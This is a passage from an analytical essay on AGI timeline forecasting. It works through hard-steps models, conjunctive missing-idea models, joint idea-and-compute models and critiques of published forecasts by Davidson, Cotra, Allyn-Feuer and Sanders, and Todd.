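Ideas that are found quickly barely count towards that number, because only the slow ones make early success rare. If the three sequential ideas take 2, 2 and 20 years on average, the mean total wait is still 24 years, but the chance of AGI within ten years is 26%, about halfway between the chances for three equal ideas and for one.

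### Hard steps in the history of life

The best-developed model of several slow requirements comes from evolutionary biology. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) to explain why two times are so close. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion. Evolution and the physics of stars are not directly related, so there is no obvious reason for the times to be similar.

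If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, so most suitable planets never produce intelligent life. Observers exist only where it evolved in time, and they should expect to find that it took much of the time available.

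He modelled the process as a series of steps, each with a constant chance per year. Easy steps are almost certain to happen in the time available, so he left them out. That leaves $n$ hard steps, whose expected waiting times are longer than the time available. When $\lambda t$ is small, $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ is close to $\lambda t$, and the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is approximately

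$$(\lambda t)^n \ \text{ in any order,} \qquad \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,t^n}{n!} \ \text{ in sequence}$$

Whether $n$ ideas can be found in any order or must be found in sequence, the chance of having them all by time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$ when $t$ is short compared with the average wait for each idea. Doubling the time then roughly doubles the chance of finding one idea and multiplies the chance of finding three by about eight. If three ideas each take a century on average, the chance of finding them all in any order is 0.09% in ten years and 0.6% in twenty. If they must be found in sequence, it is 0.015% and 0.11%, about six times lower, because only one of the six possible orders is allowed.

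Completed hard steps also tend to be evenly spaced. If all $n$ steps in a sequence finished within a window of length $L$, and their rates are tiny compared with $1/L$, then every set of dates within the window is about equally likely. The steps therefore fall like $n$ points dropped at random on a line, which cut it into $n+1$ pieces of equal average length. On average, the $k$-th step comes $k/(n+1)$ of the way through the window. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) confirms this with a step-by-step simulation of the probabilities.

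This result does not depend on the individual rates. Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) showed that the durations of the hard steps and the time left over at the end are similarly distributed. A step that usually takes a trillion years and one that usually takes twenty billion should look alike in the history of a planet that completed both. Life's early appearance on Earth is therefore poor evidence that life starts easily. Hanson's later post *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to branching paths, in which several processes compete at each stage.

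The length of the leftover piece gives an estimate of $n$. Carter thought Earth had about 5 billion habitable years left, roughly as many as had already passed, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced the estimate of the remaining time to about 1 billion years. With a window of a little over 5 billion years, an average piece of 1 billion years implies about four steps, which is Watson's (2008) best guess.

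Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fix the number of steps at four and estimate how long each would usually take, starting from log-uniform priors. They then divide the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all four steps would finish before Earth became uninhabitable, because otherwise nobody would be here to date them. After that correction, the likelihood of the dates no longer falls to zero as the expected step times grow without limit. So four steps in 4 billion years are compatible with steps that usually take anywhere from a billion years to a billion billion years.

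The biology is disputed. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells, animals and people, and each may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it. On this view, the timing depended on slow changes to the planet, such as rising oxygen.

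Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. They list five popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to the origin of *Homo sapiens*, and find an average gap of 0.84 billion years between them, with the longest gaps only two to three times the shortest. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each step could have waited for the right conditions, but replies that without hard steps it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps to be roughly equal to each other and to the habitable time remaining.

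### What carries over to AI

The $t^n$ rule is not specific to biology. It applies to AGI whenever several missing ideas are slow to find compared with the length of the forecast, so whether an idea counts as a hard step depends on that length. An idea that takes 24 years to find on average is a hard step for a forecast of the next ten years, but not for a forecast of the next century.

The rule also makes the forecast more sensitive to research effort, which $t$ can measure instead of years. Suppose effort grows 11% a year, Davidson's preferred figure for AI. Ten years of research then equal 17.6 years at the starting pace. This raises the chance of finding a single idea with a mean wait of 24 years at the starting pace from 34% to 52%, and the chance of finding three sequential ideas at eight years each from 13% to 38%. Whether AI systems will speed up research therefore matters more to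 a forecaster who believes several ideas are missing, provided they speed up the search for every one.

Some parts of a sequence may not speed up at all. Hanson separates steps that need a long random search from steps that take a roughly fixed time, and notes that the hard-steps model then applies to the time left after the fixed delays. If researchers needed two years to build on each of the first two ideas before they could look for the next, only six of the ten years would remain for searching, and the chance of finding all three would fall from 13% to 4%.

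The even-spacing result does not transfer directly to AI research, because it applies to steps that observers could only ever have seen succeed. *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the condition that the planet has already passed through the whole sequence. Forecasters of AGI know that researchers have not found the last idea, and people would have kept records of AI research whether or not it went well.

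As a result, the dates of past AI insights are much better evidence about difficulty than the dates of evolutionary steps. If researchers had found seven necessary ideas in seventy years, a forecaster could estimate a rate of about one a decade. The same pattern in evolution would be compatible with almost any slow rate. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall find that, in the evolutionary model, correcting for the observer's existence makes no difference when the steps are quick enough that success is nearly certain. The waits are then ordinary sums of exponentials.

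A forecaster can still use even spacing as a conditional prediction. Suppose that at the end of 2026 three hard ideas remain, in sequence. If AGI arrives by the end of 2036, the average dates for the three ideas are mid-2029, the end of 2031 and mid-2034. Missing the early dates should lower the forecast a good deal. If each idea takes eight years on average, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 starts at 13%, and it falls to 2.6% if researchers haven't found the first idea by the end of 2031. This check is difficult to apply because researchers may not recognise an idea as one of the three until later.

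Carter had expected dozens of hard steps, because so many stages of evolution look essential in hindsight. But his best guess was that most of them were unnecessary and that civilisation could have arisen by other routes, perhaps among egg-laying animals. Similarly, a list of the insights that led to present AI systems, or of the obstacles that researchers name today, is not a list of what AGI needs.

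Multiplying an idea's probability into the forecast is a mistake if AGI can be reached without that idea. If there are two independent routes to AGI, each needing three sequential ideas with an average wait of eight years per idea, the chance of AGI within ten years is 25%, nearly twice the chance with one route. Davidson suggests modelling alternative routes together with conjunctive requirements as future work.

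### When the number of missing ideas is unknown

Davidson motivates his conjunctive model by noting that many definitions of AGI are lists of requirements. A system might need human-level vision, language, planning and social skills, for example, or good memory and the ability to learn from few examples. The requirements could also be breakthroughs. He applies his single-idea model separately to each requirement, starting in 1956 with one virtual success, and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

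His first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of work, and he thinks that figure already allows for the possibility that AGI needs several things. He therefore holds the 25% fixed and makes each requirement easier as the number of requirements grows. With two requirements, each has a 50% chance of being met within the century, because $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and this corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/100 for each. With ten, the first-trial probability for each is about 1/17.

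| Ideas needed | AGI within the first ten years of work | AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 | about 0.0002% | 6.9% |

Requiring more ideas raises the forecast for 2021–2036, because the total probability for the century is fixed and any probability removed from the early years moves to later ones. The same holds for most other first-trial probabilities. Going from one idea to a hundred raises the forecast from 12% to 15% when the first-trial probability is 1/50, and from 1.5% to 2.9% when it is 1/1000.

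The increase has a limit. With one virtual success, the chance of having all $n$ ideas after $t$ years is $(1+M/t)^{-n}$, where $M$ is the median wait for each. As $n$ grows and $M$ shrinks to keep the century's total fixed, this approaches

$$P(T\le t)=e^{-c/t}$$

where $c$ is about 139 years for a 25% chance in the first century. The limiting forecast for 2021–2036 is 7.0%, which a hundred ideas have nearly reached. Davidson's sequential simulations, in which the field can complete at most one step a year, give a more extreme version of the same pattern. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays below that of the single-idea model for about fifty years and then overtakes it.

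These results depend on fixing the chance over a century. If a forecaster instead fixes it over the first 500 years, starts from 1/1000 and assumes a hundred independent ideas, the forecast for 2021–2036 falls to about 0.1%. Davidson thinks that this view deserves some weight but that it would be unreasonable to be confident in it.

In an appendix he asks what happens if the forecaster knows how many independent ideas are still missing at the end of 2020. He gives each idea Laplace's prior. After 64 failures, each has a $16/81$ chance of arriving by 2036, and multiplying these chances gives the chance that all the ideas arrive by then.

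| Independent ideas known to be missing | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% |

By this calculation, three missing ideas are enough to bring the forecast for 2036 below 1%. The other model gives 6.9% even when a hundred ideas are required, because it assumes only that at least one of them is still missing, without specifying how many.

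The two-idea case shows how much this matters. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 for each, and given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that one idea was still missing is 56% and the chance that both were is 44%. One missing idea has an 8.9% chance of arriving by 2036. Two have a 0.8% chance of both arriving. Weighting the two cases gives

$$0.56\times 8.9\% + 0.44\times 0.8\% \approx 5.4\%$$

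which is Davidson's figure. A forecaster who learned that neither idea had arrived would drop to 0.8%, and one who learned that researchers had found either of them would rise to 8.9%. Most of the forecast comes from the possibility that only one idea is left.

Time has a similar effect when the rates are known. Take the three sequential ideas at eight years each, and suppose 24 years have passed without AGI. Someone who knows that none of the ideas has arrived should give AGI the same 13% chance of arriving in the next ten years as at the start. Someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived should give it 52%, because two of the three ideas have probably arrived by now. Her estimate rises with each further year without AGI. Davidson's forecaster, who doesn't know the rates, eventually stops raising the estimate, because a long failure is also evidence that whichever idea remains is very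 hard.

Davidson names uncertainty about the number of missing ideas as perhaps the most interesting extension of his model. A simple version can be calculated from his Laplace figures. A forecaster who thinks one, two, three and four missing ideas are equally likely would give a 6.1% chance of AGI by 2036, and the one-idea case accounts for 80% of that probability. If she were sure that two ideas were missing, slightly fewer than her average of 2.5, she would give only 4%.

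The near-term forecast is therefore roughly the chance that only one slow idea is missing multiplied by the chance of finding it. Whether AGI needs four more ideas or forty hardly affects that forecast. The difference matters more for a 2120 forecast, since four missing ideas still leave a 14% chance of AGI by then.

All these figures have since fallen, as more time has passed without AGI. If 2026 also ends without it, Laplace's prior gives a 12% chance that one missing idea will arrive by the end of 2036, a 1.5% chance that two will and a 0.2% chance that three will.

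### Ideas with a shared difficulty

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that progress on one idea is no evidence about the others, which Davidson calls fairly unrealistic. In his extreme example, AGI needs 1,000 ideas and researchers have found 997 of them. His model still gives the last three the same 0.8% chance as if they were the only ideas AGI had ever needed, because each has remained undiscovered through 64 years of work.

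A simple alternative is to suppose that all the ideas have the same unknown yearly chance $p$, because they depend on the same methods, tools and researchers. Given $p$, the ideas arrive independently, but the forecaster doesn't know $p$. If she started from Laplace's prior and has $b-1$ failures to learn from, the chance that all $n$ missing ideas arrive in the next $m$ years is

$$E\left[\left(1-(1-p)^m\right)^n\right]=\frac{n!\,m^n}{(b+m)(b+2m)\cdots(b+nm)}$$

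Sharing one unknown $p$ across several ideas affects the chance of finding them all in two opposing ways. Success on one idea suggests that $p$ is high, which makes success on the others more likely, so the chance of finding them all is higher than the product of their separate chances. But the ideas also share their failures. Two ideas that have each gone undiscovered through 64 years of work give 128 failures at the same $p$, which lowers the estimated chance of finding either one.

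The table shows these effects separately for 2021–2036. The third column keeps each idea's chance of being discovered in that period at 20%, as if the field had only 64 failures in total. The last column counts 64 failures for each missing idea.

| Ideas missing | Independent | Shared difficulty, 64 failures in all | Shared difficulty, 64 failures per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
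| 2 | 3.9% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.15% | 1.4% | 0.02% |

If each idea's own chance is held at 20%, sharing raises the forecast for four missing ideas ninefold. Each extra idea still lowers the forecast, but by a factor of two or three instead of five. Counting every failure brings the forecast below the one that treats the ideas as independent. The joint chance for two ideas is then 2.2%, still almost twice the 1.2% from multiplying the two ideas' new, lower chances.

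The last column leaves out the ideas that researchers have already found, which raise the estimated chance. Suppose AGI needs ten ideas with a shared difficulty, researchers found seven of them in the twentieth year of looking for each, and three are still missing after 64 years. Counted across all ten ideas, that is seven successful years and 325 unsuccessful ones, which gives a yearly chance of about 2.4% per idea. The chance that all three missing ideas arrive by 2036 is then 3.9%, five times the independent figure of 0.8%.

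That example is too optimistic because it treats the three remaining ideas as typical in difficulty. Researchers tend to find easier ideas first, so the seven were found partly because they were easier. If the ideas share some of their difficulty but also differ individually, the answer should lie between 0.8% and 3.9%.

Ideas that seem separate may also turn out to be the same idea, which is a closer link than a common difficulty. One method might supply several of the four capabilities on Davidson's list: vision, language, planning and social skills. Language models, for instance, acquired translation, programming and question-answering largely from the same kind of training. A forecaster who had counted each as a separate missing idea would have multiplied three small probabilities instead of using one. Conversely, a single capability such as planning might need several unrelated insights.

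Davidson points out that a conjunctive model improves on a single-idea model as soon as any two requirements are roughly independent. But that doesn't justify multiplying together a separate probability for every item on a list of requirements. If four requirements come down to two independent ideas, one of which meets three of them, Laplace's prior gives a 4% chance of having both ideas by 2036, compared with 0.2% if all four are treated as independent.

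## Models that require both a missing idea and enough compute

AGI requires more than ideas. Researchers had most of the insights behind deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, in the 1970s and 1980s. The method made little impact until the 2010s, when computers became fast enough to train large networks. A forecaster in 1990 who considered only whether the ideas existed would have expected deep learning to succeed about twenty years before it did. In a joint model, AGI requires both a missing idea and enough compute, so it arrives when the later of the two does.

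### The later of two dates

If the two dates are independent, the chance of AGI by time $t$ is

$$P(\text{AGI by } t)=F_{\text{idea}}(t)\times F_{\text{compute}}(t)$$

This model estimates the chance of AGI by a given date by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the chance that someone has found the idea by then. The second is the chance that developers can by then afford enough compute to train an AGI that uses the idea, and to run it for no more than a human would cost. This is a conjunctive model with two requirements, except that a forecaster can project the second from spending and chip prices.

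Suppose the idea arrives at a constant rate of 3% a year. Its chance of arriving in the fourteen years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040 is then $1-e^{-0.42}$, or 34%. Suppose also that compute is equally likely to become sufficient at any point in the twenty years from the end of 2026, which gives a 70% chance by the end of 2040. If the two are independent, the chance of having both by then is $0.34\times0.70$, or 24%.

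| By the end of | Idea found | Compute sufficient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 11% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 2040 | 34% | 70% | 24% |
| 2046 | 45% | 100% | 45% |
| 2060 | 64% | 100% | 64% |

In the first few years, the idea is unlikely to have been found and compute is unlikely to be enough, so the chance of AGI grows roughly with the square of the time, as it does for two hard steps. If AGI arrives before the end of 2046, compute is the last requirement to be met in 55% of cases. After that, compute is certain to be enough, so the arrival date depends only on when the idea is found. Cheaper chips therefore raise the chance of AGI only for earlier dates. If compute became sufficient five years earlier in every case, the chance of AGI by 2040 would rise from 24% to 33%, but the chance by 2060 would stay at 64%.

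The product of the two probabilities can't exceed the smaller one. Someone who accepts the 3% rate for the missing idea can't give AGI more than a 34% chance by 2040, even if they are certain that compute will suffice by then.

### The chance that an idea is missing at all

The 24% applies only if AGI needs an idea nobody has had. If the forecaster gives that a probability $q$, and thinks that otherwise compute is the only obstacle, her forecast becomes

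$$P(\text{AGI by } t)=F_{\text{compute}}(t)\left[(1-q)+q\,F_{\text{idea}}(t)\right]$$

With $q$ at 50%, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 47%. It is 70% if she is sure that no idea is missing and 24% if she is sure that one is. Each extra ten percentage points on $q$ lower the forecast by 4.6 points. Doubling the rate at which the idea might arrive, from 3% to 6% a year, raises the forecast only from 47% to 55%. Two people can agree about how fast ideas come and how fast compute grows and still disagree widely about 2040 because they hold different values of $q$.

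There is no reference class for $q$, and informed people have given it very different values. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who published a sceptical forecast in 2023, thought it clear that the algorithms and data for AGI did not yet exist. A critic replied that, with far more compute and some fiddling, machine learning methods from 2013 could have done more or less anything that the systems of 2023 did. On that view, weak performance often only reflects too little compute, and researchers can't tell how good their ideas are until they have enough compute to test them at scale.

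These positions conflict less than they seem to, because whether an idea is missing depends on the compute budget. With $10^{41}$ FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the compute used by evolution, developers might produce general intelligence by a crude search without any new insight, but with $10^{27}$ FLOP they might need several. A forecaster must therefore decide how large the training run will be before choosing $q$. If her 70% for compute already allows for the chance that present methods are inefficient and need an enormous run, multiplying by a separate factor for a more efficient method counts the same uncertainty twice.

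### When the dates depend on each other

If the chance of the idea by 2040 is fixed at 34% and the chance of enough compute at 70%, the chance of having both can be anywhere from 4% to 34%. It is 4% if the idea turns up in every future where compute falls short, and 34% if the idea turns up only where compute suffices. If the two are independent, it is 24%. However, most realistic kinds of dependence also change the 34% or the 70%.

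**The search needs compute.** Perhaps nobody can find the idea until they can run experiments at the scale of AGI. The wait for the idea then starts on the date compute becomes sufficient, and the model becomes sequential. If that date is $s$ years away, the idea has only $14-s$ years left to arrive before the end of 2040:

$$\int_0^{14}\frac{1}{20}\left(1-e^{-0.03(14-s)}\right)ds\approx 13\%$$

The forecast falls by almost half. If experiments need less compute than AGI, so that the search can start up to four years before there is enough compute for AGI, the chance is 19%.

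This kind of dependence also changes how much we can infer from past failure. Davidson accounts for part of this with a late start date. Someone who believes the search has only just become possible shouldn't treat seventy years without AGI as evidence that the idea is rare. A rate above 3% may then be justified, which would offset some of the delay.

**The idea lowers the compute required.** Perhaps AGI is possible without the idea, but at a much higher price. Let $F_{\text{high}}$ be the chance that compute suffices without the idea and $F_{\text{low}}$ the chance that it suffices with it. Developers always reach the lower requirement first, so

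$$P=F_{\text{high}}+\left(F_{\text{low}}-F_{\text{high}}\right)F_{\text{idea}}$$

If $F_{\text{low}}$ stays at 70% and brute force has a 10% chance of working by 2040, the forecast rises from 24% to 31%. If that chance is 50%, the forecast rises to 57%, and the idea becomes a way of getting AGI sooner rather than a requirement.

More compute speeds up the search by letting researchers try more ideas. If this raises the rate of discovery by 10% a year, the rate would climb from 3% in 2026 to about 11% in 2040. The chance of the idea arriving by then would be 59%, and the chance of having both the idea and enough compute would be 41%. The 10% figure is modest. If compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has recently, each tenfold increase would raise the rate of discovery by only about a fifth.

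Uncertainty about compute growth also links the two dates. Suppose that in half of possible futures compute grows quickly, giving a 90% chance that it suffices by 2040 and a discovery rate of 4.5% a year. In the other half it grows slowly, and the figures are 50% and 1.5%. The chance of having both the idea and enough compute by 2040 is then 26%, compared with 23% if the forecaster averages each chance across the two halves and then multiplies the averages. This link adds only three points, far less than the steady rise in the rate of discovery did.

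| How the idea and compute are related | AGI by 2040 if an idea is missing | AGI by 2040 if that has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24% | 47% |
| Search starts when compute suffices for AGI | 13% | 41% |
| Search starts up to four years earlier | 19% | 44% |
| Brute force has a 10% chance without the idea | 31% | 50% |
| Compute raises the rate of discovery 10% a year | 41% | 55% |

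The forecasts differ by a factor of three in the middle column but only 1.3 in the last, because every forecast in the last column includes 35 points from the cases in which no idea is missing. The form of dependence therefore matters most to a forecaster who is confident that an idea is missing.

### How published models handle ideas that compute can't buy

The best-known compute-based forecast is Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020. She used comparisons with the human brain, the genome and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 algorithms, then estimated when someone could afford that much. New ideas enter her model as improvements in algorithms that lower the requirement year by year. This is the second kind of dependence above, with many small ideas instead of one. She assigned about a tenth of her probability to none of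 the anchors, in case the requirement is larger still, and this is the closest her model comes to including a missing idea that more compute can't replace.

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 goes further in the same direction. It multiplies the physical compute in a training run by the efficiency of the algorithms to get effective compute, so an insight that halves the requirement counts the same as doubling the chips. As effective compute grows, AI systems automate more research tasks, which speeds up progress in both chips and algorithms. Davidson varies the requirement to reflect uncertainty, but within any single run of the model, enough effective compute always produces AGI. Someone who believes in a missing idea can express this only by setting the requirement extremely high. This is a poor substitute, because more spending predictably closes the gap to a high requirement but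 does not predictably shorten the wait for an idea.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released a model at the end of 2025 that is also based on effective compute. It extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete until they can do an AI company's coding, then models the automation of researchers' judgement about which experiments to run. Ideas arrive continuously, at a rate that depends on labour, judgement and experimental compute. The model could represent a missing idea only as a flattening of the trend or as a requirement much further off than the trend suggests.

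*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is closer to a true joint model. It aims to map disagreements about AI risk rather than to produce a date, and users can enter their own probabilities in its software. The part on timing covers several routes to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing. The routes include current deep learning with ordinary improvements, simulated evolution, combinations of learning with hand-written symbolic rules, methods drawn from cognitive science, and emulation of a human brain. Each route succeeds once both its hardware and its software requirements are met, and the forecast date is when the first route succeeds.

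The model includes all three kinds of dependence. Better algorithms reduce the hardware requirement for deep learning. Users can choose whether algorithms improve with time or with compute. Brain emulation is sequential, because the neuroscience it needs follows better scanning technology after a delay. The model has no loops, a limitation its builders acknowledge. AI that has not yet reached the goal can therefore speed up progress by a set amount, but the faster progress can't lead to further speedups.

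The model treats software in much less detail than hardware. People who think deep learning is missing something tend to favour the symbolic and cognitive-science routes, but the builders said they didn't know how to model success on those routes and asked readers for suggestions. As a placeholder, they assumed that software is easier to find if intelligence is generally easy to improve near the human level. For deep learning itself, a user who thinks present methods can't reach the goal can assume that nobody will assemble suitable training data or environments. Alternatively, she can multiply the compute requirement by a large factor to reflect the chance that training gets stuck, which treats the missing idea as a need for more compute.

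The builders also describe two opposing biases in models with this structure. If every estimated date contains some error, the requirement that seems to come last probably has an error on the late side, so taking the later of two dates makes the forecast later. Taking the earliest of several routes makes it earlier. The builders are unsure which bias is larger and do not correct for either.

Requiring both a missing idea and enough compute lowers the probability of AGI, but having several possible routes can offset much of that reduction. In the running example, adding a second route with its own missing idea and the same compute requirement raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 24% to 40%. A third raises it to 50%. The gains shrink because all three routes depend on the same 70% chance of enough compute.

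### Multiplying many requirements

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the joint approach to a longer list of ten requirements, estimating the chance of each on the assumption that the previous ones had been met. They gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. The table combines their last five requirements, which concern events that could derail progress.

| Requirement by 2043 | Chance, given those above | Running product |
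|---|---|---|
| Algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic time and compute | 60% | 60% |
| Training methods that let AI systems learn those tasks quickly | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and power to deploy at scale | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation, war, pandemic or similar events | 38% | 0.4% |

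They argue that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high probabilities at each step, and that even 3% seems unlikely.

Their target is more demanding than Davidson's AGI, which covers only cognitive tasks and does not require robots or enough chips for wide deployment. An expensive system that outperformed people at everything would not meet their target, nor would a cheap one with uneven abilities. Only the first three rows are relevant to Davidson's definition, and they give 3.8%.

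Running costs contribute more to the low forecast than missing ideas or any other requirement, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think efficiency would have to improve by at least five orders of magnitude. They give the algorithms requirement a 60% chance of being met within twenty years. One of them said the algorithms clearly didn't exist in 2023, so the 60% corresponds to a discovery rate of about 4.6% a year, higher than the 3% in the running example.

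Their critics attacked that row in particular. A system that needs a hundred thousand times less compute per task can come from better chips, better algorithms or a mixture of the two. If algorithms turn out much better than nature's, chips don't need to improve as much. Treating each as a separate requirement with a fixed threshold ignores the chance that a surplus in one makes up for a shortfall in the other. The critic who raised the 2013 comparison gave the analogy of adding up five independent quantities, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The sum has an even chance of being above its average, but someone who required all five quantities to be above their own averages would put that chance at 1 in 32.

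Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied treating the steps as independent. Each of their figures is conditional on the earlier steps, and they said their forecast for chip production would have been far below 46% if they had not already assumed success on algorithms and cost. If the conditional figures are right, their product is right even when the steps are correlated. The dispute is over whether anyone can estimate such figures well.

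A made-up case shows how large the error from multiplying unconditional probabilities can be. Suppose there are ten requirements, and the world is equally likely to be one where AI progress is easy or one where it is hard. Each requirement independently has a 90% chance of being met in the easy world and a 25% chance in the hard world, so its overall chance is 57.5%. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%, the same as the published forecast. The correct probability of meeting all ten is 17%, nearly all of it from the easy world. Meeting the first requirement makes the easy world more likely, so a forecaster who conditioned properly would give the second requirement 76%, the third 85%, and the later ones close to 90%.

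People find such revisions difficult. Someone who gives a step a 16% chance has reasons, and if the step succeeds, some of those reasons were wrong. Those reasons probably also lowered her estimates for later steps, so she has to imagine having been wrong and work out which of her other beliefs should change. There is little direct evidence on how badly people do this. One analyst looked at the reviewers of Joseph Carlsmith's multi-step estimate of the risk of an AI takeover. In 13 of 15 pairs of steps, reviewers who gave one step a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. He told readers to put almost no trust in this result, partly because the 15 correlations aren't independent, and he wondered whether he would have included it if it hadn't supported his argument.

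If the first five requirements on the list have only a 1% chance of being met by 2043, they will probably be met very late in that period, if at all. That would leave little time afterwards for a war or a pandemic to intervene, so a 62% chance of derailment looks too high. But removing derailment altogether would only raise the forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%.

Alternative routes could matter more. A system that could do AI and engineering research might design the robots and chips itself, before anyone had met those requirements separately. In reply, one of the two forecasters suggested that the main disagreement was over how fast AI improves itself. If it improves quickly, success at an early step makes the later ones much more likely, so the conditional probabilities should be much closer to 100%.

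### If inputs stop growing so fast around 2030

The models so far assume that compute grows or arrives at a steady rate. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in early 2025 that compute can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. He estimated that a training run in 2028 would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay from their profits. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, and the one after that trillions. At early 2025 chip sales, AI would use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use more than 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce about five times as many, but fifty times would be very hard. The supply of skilled researchers, which has been doubling every one to three years, would also run short.

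He concluded that the yearly chance of a decisive advance peaks between about 2028 and 2032. Either AI systems by then help with research or earn enough to pay for further growth, or the growth slows and the yearly chance drops. He put the two outcomes at roughly even odds, while admitting that his estimate moved between 30% and 80% from day to day. (He was forecasting AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, a lower bar than Davidson's AGI.)

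He somewhat overstates the slowdown. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 50% a year instead of tripling, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. Tripling both every year multiplies effective compute by 243 in 2.5 years. If each grew 50% a year, the same gain would take just under seven years. It would take about 14 only if their combined growth were 50% a year.

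The conclusion that the yearly chance falls depends on the assumption that each discovery makes the next one harder, so that a steady pace of progress needs ever more researchers. For this reason, Todd expects powerful AI to come when compute and labour are growing fastest. Davidson's definition of a trial is consistent with this, since it makes trials rarer once growth slows. If each unit of research instead has the same chance of finding the missing idea, the yearly chance stops rising when research effort stops growing, but it doesn't fall.

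The difference is large. Suppose inputs triple every year through 2030 and then grow 10% a year, and both versions are set to give AGI a 34% chance of arriving in 2027–2030.

| Assumption about discovery | AGI in 2027–2030 | AGI in 2031–2040, if not before |
|---|---|---|
| Each tripling of inputs has the same chance | 34% | 9% |
| Each unit of input has the same chance | 34% | 99% |

The 99% figure is based on a known chance per unit. A forecaster who doesn't know the chance and estimates it from past failures, starting with one virtual success, would give 80%, compared with 7% under the first assumption.

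A missing idea doesn't clearly fit either assumption. If every attempt to find it is equally promising, a large, stable field keeps a high chance of finding it each year. If researchers try the best approaches first, that chance falls over time, as Todd describes.

Slower growth in compute also affects the two factors in the joint model differently. Suppose the chance that compute suffices is 20% at the end of 2026, rises by ten points a year to 60% at the end of 2030, and then stays there because spending has reached its limit. Suppose also that the rate for the missing idea is still 3%. The table gives the chance that AGI arrives in a particular year if it hasn't arrived before.

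| Chance that an idea is missing | 2030 | 2031 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Growth in compute can't stop this abruptly in practice, so the drop from 2030 to 2031 is exaggerated. The drop is steepest for people who think AGI lacks only compute, because they expect no progress towards it in years when compute doesn't grow. For people who are sure an idea is missing, the drop is small and starts from a lower peak.

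Todd sees AI progress mostly as engineering, with new ideas appearing regularly as a by-product of growth. By his count, a new driver of progress on the scale of reasoning models has appeared every one or two years, so he expects at least one more by about 2028, with some chance of an advance as fundamental as deep learning. He also says that slower growth in compute makes a new paradigm less likely. That follows if testing a new paradigm takes compute at the frontier, but if the missing idea takes little compute to test, researchers could keep looking for it with the compute they already had.

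## Adding evidence of progress to the models

The only fact these models use about the results of seventy years of AI research is that nobody has built AGI. They would give the same forecast whether today's best system could barely play draughts or could write most of a company's software. Davidson's isolated forecaster also knows how much labour and computation went into the field, but not how capable the resulting systems are.

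Davidson left evidence of progress out on purpose. Other methods depend on hard questions that informed people answer very differently, such as what percentage of the way to AGI researchers have come since 1956, and he wanted to know what someone could reasonably believe before answering them. He then lists evidence that should change that person's estimated probability of AGI. The gap between current systems and AGI should lower their estimate for the next few years, by an amount that depends on how wide they think the gap is and how fast and steadily it is closing. Expert surveys and Cotra's compute forecast should raise their estimate a little, because both gave higher probabilities than his. Economic history could push it either way. US income per person has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which counts against an imminent transformation, but some models of world output over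 the very long run predict that growth will speed up this century.

He also advises against using a waiting-time model at all to predict the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date, or to predict anything people can already measure and extrapolate, such as transistor counts.

Some forecasters think AI research has reached that stage. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, measures the distance by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the uplift at 2x in August 2026 and estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He thinks an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers would correspond to about 20x. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

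$$5\times\log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

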